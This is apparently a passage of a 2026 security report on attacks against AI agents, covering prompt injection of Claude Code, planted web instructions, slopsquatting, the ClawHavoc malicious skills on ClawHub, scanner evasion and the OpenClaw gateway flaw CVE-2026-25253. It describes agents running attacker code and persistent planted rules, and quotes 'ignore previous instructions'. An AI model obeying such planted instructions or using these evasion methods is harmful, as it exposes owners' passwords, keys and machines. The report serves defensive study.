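In August 2026 Rehberger tested a newer model than any in INFUSE with an attack designed for it. He asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides which actions may go ahead without asking the user. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, and the agent ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts. Claude refused to run a program supplied by the site and wrote a replacement, but Rehberger had planned for this, and his code ran along with the replacement.

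According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode was a convenience feature, not a security guarantee. But auto mode had become the default earlier that month, so many people were using it without having chosen it. Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs auto mode made matters worse by blocking the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

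Two weeks earlier, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) got a similar result in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. The researcher gave the agent a project folder containing a single picture and started it with a routine setup command. In 6 of 10 trials on a Mac, the agent downloaded and ran untrusted code, and neither the classifier nor macOS stopped the code. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%. Even 30% would be serious, because criminals can repeat the attack on any number of computers.

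### Hidden instructions on real websites

Researchers produced these results by attacking their own machines. Searches of the public web have found many instructions aimed at AI systems, but most are crude and few involve malware.

Unit 42's March 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents*, which included the instruction to delete a database, describes 12 cases on real sites. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. None of the 12 included an instruction to download malware. The closest was a page with commands to delete all the files on a machine and overload its processor. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were making the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%).

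Unit 42 rates these cases by the harm the attackers intended, because it has little information about which attacks worked. Its "critical" rating for the database instruction doesn't mean anyone lost a database. Its most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an AI reviewer in actual use.

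In April 2026 Google reported on a search for instructions to AI systems planted in web pages. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of such instructions. Its Gemini model sorted the results, and people then checked them. Many of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempt it published was unlikely to work, and most pages with such attempts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

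The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents can now do more on an attacker's behalf and automation is making attacks cheaper. These incentives make the forecast plausible.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had added about 80% of the instructions themselves, often to confuse or block bots that collect text from their pages. The most common template was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

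The team also tested how 13 models responded to such instructions when summarising web pages. In 5,200 trials, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. These results are compatible with Rehberger's 60% to 80% because Khodayari and colleagues tested the kind of generic text already on the web, while he had designed an attack for one particular agent.

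Both archive searches probably missed the more effective attacks, because they looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The text on Rehberger's 2024 page politely asked the computer to download a tool, without using any phrase like that. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and neither search covered private email.

Searches for attacks can overcount as well as undercount, because text written for AI systems isn't always an attack. Unit 42's report begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow its examples. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, has a separate category for projects that use hidden text to coordinate their own agents. A filter that removed every hidden instruction would break those projects' tools.

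Neither Unit 42 nor Google documents a case in which a web page got someone's agent to install malware. This is some reassurance, but weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because the victim may not have been watching and the agent may have finished its job as usual. An investigator who found the infection later might see only that the owner's account had downloaded and started a program. Criminals also have less reason to target agents while ClickFix still works on people, but that could change as more people leave agents running.

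### Software packages that don't exist

An agent can install malware even if nobody has planted an instruction telling it to. Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Agents do the same, sometimes for owners who don't know what a package is. For example, an agent asked to transcribe a folder of recordings may write a short program and install the two or three packages it needs.

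A language model can recommend a package that doesn't exist, because it produces names that fit the patterns in its training text, and a name that fits may not belong to a real package. Normally this does no harm, because the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. But almost anyone can register an unused name on PyPI and npm. An attacker can ask a popular model for help with many common tasks, collect the names of nonexistent packages it recommends, and register the ones that keep coming up. The next agent that makes the same mistake then downloads the attacker's package instead of getting an error.

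Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of well-known names. The attacker doesn't have to know who the victim is or get the victim's agent to read anything. The package can also work as promised, so the agent completes the task and has no error to investigate.

The defenses described so far mostly address other problems. A filter for planted instructions finds none, because the model made the mistake while carrying out the owner's request. SmartScreen and Gatekeeper rarely apply, because package managers (the programs that install packages) generally don't label what they download. Many packages can run code during installation, with the permissions of the account the agent uses. Antivirus software may catch a known malicious file but can miss a new one.

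An approval prompt would help only if the owner could tell a real package name from an invented one. Few people could do that for an unfamiliar name, and looking it up would only confirm that the package exists, because the attacker has registered it. A better check is one the installer can make without asking the owner, such as refusing any package that is only a few days old or isn't on an approved list. An age limit would give registries time to find and remove malicious packages, but an attacker could register a name and wait. An approved list is safer, but somebody has to maintain it, and the agent can't use a legitimate package until it is listed. Attackers can also publish malware as a skill, which an owner may choose and install herself.

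## Malicious skills on OpenClaw's ClawHub marketplace

OpenClaw owners add abilities to their agent by installing skills. In late January 2026, when the agent was just becoming popular, attackers began uploading hundreds of malicious ones. Steinberger was still settling on a name for the agent at the time. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), it was first called Clawdbot, which he had to change after a trademark request, and then briefly Moltbot.

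Most owners find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. At the time of the attacks, publishing there required only a skill file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Nobody verified the account holder's identity. The marketplace also grew too fast for people to review every skill. The security company Koi (2026) counted 2,857 skills at the start of February and more than 10,700 two weeks later. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 in June.

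### What a skill contains

A skill's instructions and a short description are in a file called SKILL.md. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent loads the full instructions into its prompt when the description makes the skill seem useful for the task. The team, from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected 67,453 skills from ClawHub on 31 May. Only about 20% came with files other than SKILL.md, and about 10% included code.

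Most skills are just text, but text is enough for an attack because the agent can carry out the instructions in it. A conventional infostealer needs code to find the victim's passwords and send them away. A malicious skill can instead tell the agent to send a settings file to a certain address as part of "setup". If the model follows that instruction, the agent finds the file and sends it.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that a skill's scripts can run directly on the computer without the model inspecting their code. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests does little to stop malicious code that it never reads.

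### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited every skill on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose subjects that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 supposed connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. Another 29 skills had names close to "clawhub", to catch people who mistyped it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above the genuine ones.

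Suppose an owner installs one of the YouTube skills. Its documentation looks professional, but the helper program listed as required under "Prerequisites" is malware.

On Windows, the link leads to a password-protected ZIP archive, and the instructions include the password. The password keeps automated scanners from looking inside. The archive contains a trojan that can record keystrokes.

On a Mac, the link leads to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into the Terminal. Part of the command is encoded, so a person can't easily read it, and another part displays an official-looking installer address as a decoy. The command fetches a script from the attackers' server. The script downloads the final program, removes any quarantine label that would make macOS check it, and starts it.

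Koi identified this program as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords from browsers and the macOS keychain, data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, and files from the Desktop and Documents folders. It also takes SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

The method is much like ClickFix, but it uses a skill's documentation instead of a web page. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub collections, found a fake prerequisite in 86.3% of them. It describes most of the sample as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new form.

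VirusTotal analysed a fake "Yahoo Finance" skill from a publisher with 314 malicious uploads. The skill contained almost no code and no antivirus engine flagged it, but 16 of VirusTotal's about 70 engines flagged the Mac program it ultimately led to. A user's antivirus software might therefore have stopped the infection, but this protection was unreliable because most engines missed the program.

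### Persuading the owner or directing the agent

The ClawHavoc instructions that Koi published told a person to open an archive or paste a command. But the agent reads the same text, and if it can use the command line, it may follow the steps itself. Unit 42 describes the early skills as instructing the agent to run the encoded command. Both accounts can be right, because what happens depends on the agent's settings and how the model responds, as well as the wording. The agent might also pass the request on to its owner, who may trust the agent more than a stranger's web page.

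Which defenses work depends on whether the agent or the owner starts the malware. If an agent in a sandbox starts it, the sandbox limits the malware too. If the owner pastes the command into her Terminal, the malware runs with her account's permissions and the agent's sandbox doesn't restrict it. An owner who would never paste a stranger's command isn't protected by that caution if her agent runs the command overnight.

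A few skills could do harm once installed, without anyone having to be tricked further. One weather skill fetched the forecast, but its script also sent an outside server OpenClaw's settings file, where owners usually keep the keys to their AI services. Two skills for a prediction market hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code. In one of them, the backdoor opened as soon as the agent loaded the script to read its help message, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). The attacker could then type commands on the victim's computer.

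The security company ESET warns that agents can install harmful skills on their own initiative. For example, an owner who asks her agent for help with invoices and lets it find the tools could get a malicious skill without seeing its page on ClawHub.

### Instructions that remain after the skill is gone

Deleting a malicious skill doesn't necessarily undo its effects, because the skill can use the agent or a script to add lines to the text files that hold OpenClaw's standing instructions and memory. These files include SOUL.md for the agent's character, AGENTS.md for its operating rules, and MEMORY.md for long-term facts and preferences.

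VirusTotal found a skill called devinism, advertised as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents. Its installer wrote reminders into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads automatically in later sessions. The reminders could remain even after the owner deleted the skill's folder. A criminal could use the same method to plant a rule such as "always run commands without asking".

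Another skill, wake-up, added a HEARTBEAT.md file with instructions to process it every four hours. This kept the agent in contact with the skill author's server, where it could collect new instructions. The skill also directed the agent to recruit other agents. VirusTotal thought the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment, but its author could have sent harmful instructions later.

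Restarting OpenClaw's gateway doesn't remove planted text either, because it clears the current conversation but leaves the files on the disk. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses such restarts to test whether planted text still affects the agent. Text planted in MEMORY.md won't always do so, because OpenClaw loads that file only in private sessions, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that memory carried over between sessions fairly unreliably. SOUL.md and AGENTS.md are probably better targets for an attacker.

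Some skills used older methods to keep access. One tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow remote login. According to Unit 42, the fake auto-updaters in the early campaigns scheduled a recurring job that kept contacting the attackers' server after the owner removed the skill.

After deleting a malicious skill, the owner should therefore also check the instruction files, scheduled jobs and login keys for changes, and replace any password or key that the agent could access. VirusTotal recommends making the instruction files read-only by default and reviewing every change. This is practical for SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which should rarely change, but harder for MEMORY.md, because the agent writes to it during normal use.

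### How many malicious skills there were

Published counts of malicious skills range from a few dozen to more than 3,000. *ClawdPwned*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found 49 likely malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 in a copy of ClawHub from April. The highest count, from ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026*, covers several marketplaces.

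| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | Skills that Koi's researcher validated |
| VirusTotal, 2 February | More than 3,016 | "Hundreds" | Skills that an AI model judged to have malicious characteristics |
| Antiy, 5 February, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | ClawHub uploads | At least 1,184 | Skills traced to twelve accounts |
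| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | The first count, continued as ClawHub grew |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | Likely malicious skills in an audit of AI-specific risks |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | Skills confirmed by running them and by human review |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | ClawHub's own automated verdicts |
| ESET, March to May | Almost 900,000 | More than 3,000 | Skills blocked as malicious, from several marketplaces |

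The early counts of malicious skills mostly measure how often a few attackers uploaded the same skills. Antiy, a Chinese security company, traced 677 of its 1,184 skills to one account. Its total is higher than Koi's later one, perhaps because Antiy included skills that ClawHub had already removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts a skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or account. It reports only 76 malicious skills because its researchers manually confirmed each one and didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

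*ClawdPwned* examined almost as many skills as Koi's first audit but found far fewer malicious ones, 49 in all. It may have used a copy of ClawHub from which many ClawHavoc skills were already gone. It also applied different criteria. For example, it counted a shopping skill that isn't on Koi's list because the skill collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself.

The share of ClawHub skills that are malicious seems to have fallen as the marketplace grew. Koi's first count found that 12% of all skills were malicious. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found about 17% among the skills it analysed in the first weeks. The April study found just under 1%. Removals and the large number of new skills probably explain much of the drop, but its size is uncertain because the studies used different methods.

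ESET's numbers also vary by publication date. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that ESET scanned more than 800,000 skills and found over 25,000 suspicious and over 2,500 malicious. According to TechIntelPro's *ESET Invests €40M in AI Cybersecurity Innovation* (2026), ESET announced on 19 May that it had scanned nearly 800,000 skills and blocked more than 3,000. Both counts come from one continuing scan, so they shouldn't be added together. ESET's malicious category includes skills that direct an agent to use hacking tools, some of which security testers use legitimately.

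"Suspicious" is an even less consistent label. For ESET, it can mean a skill that a small change would make malicious, such as one that rewrites its own instructions. ESET's label covers less than 3% of the skills scanned, while ClawHub's automated review applied it to 38% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' collection (25,504 of 67,453).

The number of victims is unknown. These figures count each malicious skill once, whether it infected nobody or a thousand people. Downloads aren't a reliable count of victims either, because the attackers inflated them and because researchers and automated programs also download skills. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention, not use. A person who installed a ClawHavoc skill was infected only if they or their agent then ran the fake prerequisite.

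### How ClawHub responded

Steinberger added a way for users to report skills within days of Koi's findings, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*.

According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each skill's files into an archive and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise, it uploads the archive to VirusTotal for antivirus checks and a review by Google's Gemini model, which looks for actions such as downloading outside programs or reading sensitive data. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day.

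Most known malicious skills eventually disappeared. Of the 627 in *From Instructions to Exploits*, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records on 15 July, all labelled malicious or suspicious. These figures don't show how long the others had been available or how many people installed them before they disappeared.

Unit 42 tested the new defenses by looking for malicious skills that had got past them between February and May, and found five that people could still download. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a fake prerequisite, a text-sharing page and an encoded command, but delivered a different Mac infostealer from a new server. ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict for the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had used the same method.

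The third skill, omnicogg, hid Atomic Stealer's download command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. The security company JFrog exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal.

The other two didn't install malware. One, money-radar, offered financial advice and steered users to products that paid its publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

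OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. Five skills are too few to estimate how many others got through, and Unit 42's parent company sells protection against this kind of threat. But the TradingView skills show that ClawHub could still miss a well-known attack three months after it began scanning.

Publisher rules offered little additional protection. A week's wait for new accounts delays attackers but doesn't identify them, and they can prepare several accounts in advance. Koc and colleagues describe digital signatures for skills as proposed but not yet implemented on ClawHub. Signatures would let an owner check that nobody had altered a skill since it was signed, but a dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious skill.

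### Why scanners miss malicious instructions

OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature. An AI reviewer can read such instructions, but the text alone is often not enough to judge what they would lead an agent to do.

For example, ESET examined a skill that used Google's Gemini service to score videos, which required reading the owner's access key from a settings file. A skill built to steal the key would read it too, and the author could change this one to send the key to himself. ESET blocked the skill as malicious, but another scanner could reasonably pass it.

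Useful skills need powerful abilities, so a scanner can't block every skill that has them. Of the skills ESET selected for closer analysis, 84% ran commands and 31% downloaded outside tools. ESET notes that many of these behaviors are legitimate and that the risk depends on how and why a skill combines them.

The harmful part may also be outside the skill. If a skill sends the agent to a web page, the page can be harmless when the scanner visits and dangerous a week later. The skill's files and their hash stay the same, so rescanning them finds nothing new. ESET's scanner follows links and runs the skill in a sandbox, which should catch more attacks. But Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses its tool calls during each run, so a skill that passes a test may still cause harm on an owner's computer.

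Using several scanners helps less than expected because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules that search for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would allow. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection.

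VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's review classified as malicious. SkillSpector flagged 7% of those, but 75% of the skills classified as suspicious. These figures suggest that VirusTotal is better at finding malicious files, while SkillSpector mostly warns about skills with too much power. They don't show which scanner is more accurate, because the final verdict came from another language model that had been given the scanners' results.

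Xiong and Zhang instead compared the scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results and discussed their disagreements. Of the skills they thought needed a human check, the most sensitive scanner flagged about 61% and the least sensitive about 22%. These aren't malware detection rates, because the reviewers considered privacy and financial concerns as well as malice. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. Still, a clean result from any one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

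User feedback does little to make up for what the scanners miss. Almost 78% of the skills in Xiong and Zhang's June collection had no stars and no comments. A skill can also change after an owner has checked it. ESET warns that a publisher could make a good skill malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone notices. An owner can avoid this by keeping the version she has checked and reviewing each update before installing it, but she would then have to install security fixes by hand too.

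By November, ClawHub was checking skills with its own rules, SkillSpector, and a scanner from Tencent, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). The study found no scanner on the skill sites skillsmp.com and skills.rest.

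## Security flaws in OpenClaw's local gateway

The malicious skills on ClawHub mostly worked by getting the owner or her agent to follow a stranger's instructions. An attacker who targets OpenClaw's gateway may not need either to do so. The gateway is ordinary software that runs all day, accepts connections and can run commands, so a mistake in its code can let an attacker take over the whole computer even if the model makes no bad decisions.

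### What the gateway controls

Each computer runs a single gateway, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The owner can send it instructions through a Mac app, a command-line tool or a browser page called the Control UI. She can also pair other computers and phones with it, so the agent can act on them too. An attacker who takes over the gateway on her Mac mini may therefore be able to run commands on a laptop paired with it.

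OpenClaw keeps WhatsApp credentials and the keys to AI services in files in the owner's home folder. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*, written when the agent was called Moltbot, reported that these secrets were in plain text and that deleted ones could remain in backup files. Infostealer malware could copy them without attacking the gateway.

A program that connects to the gateway normally has to present a password or a token, which is a long secret string. Anyone who steals the owner's token can use it to get the same control over the agent as the owner.

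Outside a container, the gateway by default listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't connect. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that a gateway in a container instead accepts connections on all of the container's network addresses by default. Someone who chose a container for safety could therefore expose the gateway to other machines, depending on how she set up the container's network.

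### How a web page can reach a local service

The loopback address blocks connections from other computers but not from programs on the same computer. One of those programs is the browser, which runs code from every site the owner visits. When a page's code connects to the loopback address, the connection comes from the owner's own machine.

Browsers' same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading most of what another site or a local service returns. It doesn't cover WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a page and a server. A browser generally lets any page open a WebSocket to any address and attaches a header naming the site the page came from. The server has to check this header and refuse sites it doesn't trust. OpenClaw's gateway uses WebSockets, and in January 2026 it didn't check the header.

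### The one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253

The missing check was one of two flaws used in an attack that the security company depthfirst published on 1 February 2026. The other was that the Control UI accepted a gateway address from the link used to open it, saved the address and immediately connected to it, sending the owner's stored token. GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), the official advisory, confirms that clicking such a link or visiting a malicious site was enough to leak the token.

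A stolen token is of little use by itself against a gateway that accepts only local connections. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how its researcher used the victim's browser to get around this restriction. RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer.

If an owner has used the Control UI before, her browser has stored the token. When she visits the attacker's page, the page opens her Control UI in a background window, using a link that sets the attacker's server as the gateway. The Control UI then sends the token to that server. Code on the attacker's page, still running in her browser, connects to her real gateway with the stolen token. The gateway accepts the token because it is genuine and the gateway doesn't check which site the connection came from.

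The token gave the attacker administrator rights, including the right to change the agent's safety settings. The attacker could turn off approval prompts and make commands run directly on the computer instead of in a container, then run any command the owner's account could. The whole sequence took milliseconds, and the owner didn't have to type or approve anything.

The attack didn't involve the model. OpenClaw's sandbox didn't help, because the attacker could switch it off through the gateway. A sandbox around the gateway itself, such as the one MXC can provide, would have limited the damage if the gateway couldn't change that sandbox's settings.

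MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the public catalog of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw released the fix, version 2026.1.29, on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published its findings, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it. GitHub lists every version up to 2026.1.28 as affected, while depthfirst gives 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable one. A stolen token can still work after the update, so owners who suspect a leak should also replace the token.

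depthfirst tested the attack on its own installation and didn't report any victims. But a second person had found and reported the same mistake independently, so criminals could probably have found it too.

Later flaws gave web pages other ways to reach the gateway. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) described how a malicious page could try to guess a local gateway's password. This attack was harder because it worked only on gateways with a password, and the page had to guess correctly. Another flaw let pages from untrusted sites get administrator access when the gateway relied on a separate server to log people in, according to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286*.

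### Gateways exposed to the internet

Some people put their gateway directly on the internet, perhaps to use the agent away from home. OpenClaw recommends using an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection with its own login, for remote access.

Internet-scanning companies began counting exposed gateways as soon as OpenClaw became popular. On 31 January 2026, Censys, one of these companies, found 21,639 web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Its search, described in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, left out pages with the new name OpenClaw, so the true number of exposed gateways was probably a little higher.

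The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses in early February and considered 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 12,812 were open to remote code execution. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them.

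Later totals are much larger. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable. That would be about 3%, a far smaller share than SecurityScorecard's, though the two sources may define "exploitable" differently.

A scan shows that a gateway's login page can be reached from the internet, but not that anyone got past the login. Censys found that most of the gateways it could reach still required a token. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found more than 17,500 exposed instances, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting services rather than typical personal computers. A rented server may hold only a test installation, or it may hold credentials for its owner's email.

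The same scan labels all 17,500 instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, but it describes a different flaw that let anyone download stored keys without logging in. Its count is therefore poor evidence about the one-click attack. No internet scan could measure that risk properly, because the attack also worked on gateways that accepted only local connections, which don't appear in scans.

### Hundreds of published flaws

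CVE-2026-25253 was one of the first of many security flaws reported in OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Accepts connections and checks who is connecting | 121 |
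| Messaging channels | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 |
| Command filter | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool calls | Turn the model's requests into actions | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a container | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load add-ons | 28 |
| Model's prompt | Combines instructions with outside text | 11 |
| Other parts | Operating system, model provider, other agents | 6 |

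The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Many of the messaging flaws came from a simple mistake that programmers repeated for different services. For example, an owner could let her friend Alice command the agent by listing Alice's Telegram username. If Alice later gave up the username, whoever claimed it next could command the agent. In OpenClaw's own tests, this was the expected behavior. The fix was to accept only Telegram's permanent account numbers.

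The command filter checked the text of each command, but the same command can be written in many ways, so attackers could keep finding versions that the filter missed.

Only 11 advisories concerned text that reaches the model. Prompt injection could be a bigger problem than this count suggests, because OpenClaw counts it as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a control such as a login or a sandbox. The table also shows that many things can go wrong in the rest of the software.

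*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a careful model can't make up for such mistakes. A model may refuse a dangerous request, for instance, but the refusal has no effect if the code that reads the model's answer discards it. Most of these mistakes are familiar programming errors, but they are more serious in an agent because its code can already run commands and use the owner's passwords.

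Standard tools for finding errors in code also missed most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these tools on 217 OpenClaw advisories, and the tools found 21.7% and 13.8% of the flaws. With rules written for agents, they found 66.8% and 75.1%, but the rules also produced so many false alarms that people had to check the results by hand.

The number of reported OpenClaw flaws depends on which records are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted 602 advisories by 15 May. Pirch and colleagues cite just over 100 flaws in late April because they counted only those with a CVE number. Socket, a software-security company, reports that many OpenClaw advisories never got one. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), a public list kept by the researcher Jerry Gamblin, combines advisories and CVE records and updates every hour.

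OpenClaw's high count of reported flaws doesn't prove that it is less secure than a rival that fewer people have examined. Many of the flaws are fixed in current versions. According to Radical Notion, a site that tracks software flaws, none of OpenClaw's 680 CVE entries is on the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but the agency may never learn of attacks on home users.

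### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues also attacked the four agents they examined. They wanted to know whether the software around the model can keep the system safe when an attacker tricks the model, as an operating system's kernel should when an attacker tricks a user.

Researchers ran up to 16 attacks each on OpenClaw and other agents, using the recommended settings. The attacks included reading another user's secrets, changing the agent's own program and deleting its logs. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and 7 each on IronClaw and Nanobot, though a few didn't apply to the last two. Properly configured sandboxes blocked the attacks they were meant to stop.

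The OpenClaw result depends heavily on the model. The main test used Qwen 3.5, an open model. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked, although they didn't spend time adapting the ones that failed. A better model can stop many attacks that OpenClaw would allow, but an owner can't rely on it to stop them all.

The attacks in this study also came from people or add-ons that the owner had already given access. Eleven came from someone allowed to message the agent, and five from an installed skill. OpenClaw's maintainers don't promise protection against either.

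### The Codex CLI flaw

Coding agents have had similar problems with trusting the wrong source. In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw in Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent. A project folder could include settings that made Codex load a list of MCP servers from the same folder. When a programmer started Codex there, it ran whatever command was listed for each server without asking for approval.

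Anyone who could add files to a shared project could run commands on the computers of colleagues who opened it with Codex. As with OpenClaw's gateway, the attacker didn't have to fool the model. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Who is responsible for safe use

OpenClaw's maintainers expect owners to understand what they are running. In January 2026, the maintainers told users that no setup was "perfectly secure" and to think carefully about who can message the agent, where it can act and what it can access.

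OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes one owner, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools can use its permissions, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways. By default, the agent runs commands without asking for approval, which the maintainers call a deliberate choice, not a vulnerability. But they assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and they advise owners to limit the damage by restricting access and using sandboxes.

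Pirch and colleagues object that average users can't be expected to have the expert knowledge needed to choose stricter settings, and argue that software should be secure without it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) is a guide for students and office workers, which suggests that OpenClaw's users already include many people who lack the expertise to follow the maintainers' advice.

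The maintainers' position is reasonable for choices that owners make themselves, such as exposing a gateway to the internet. It isn't reasonable for the one-click flaw, which affected people who had kept the safe default and only opened a web page. Those people could do little except install the update quickly.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* recommends turning off automatic downloads for programs that update through npm, as OpenClaw does, and reviewing each package first. This helps against a poisoned update but delays security fixes. OpenClaw published about six advisories a day during the period Suwansathit and colleagues studied, far more than most owners could follow.

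Belgium's cybersecurity center published an emergency advisory on 2 February, and China's industry ministry issued a security alert on 5 February, according to *CVE-2026-25253 Explained* on the unofficial site OpenClaw Hub. Microsoft's security team went further, writing that "for most environments, the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it", as quoted by Bhardwaj in *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours*.

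## The Nx attack, in which malware used installed AI assistants

Malware already running on a computer can start an AI agent the way the owner does, so it doesn't need a flaw in the agent to use it. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, calls the Nx attack of August 2025 the first documented case of this. Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test software, has about six million installations a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack.

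### How the attackers poisoned Nx

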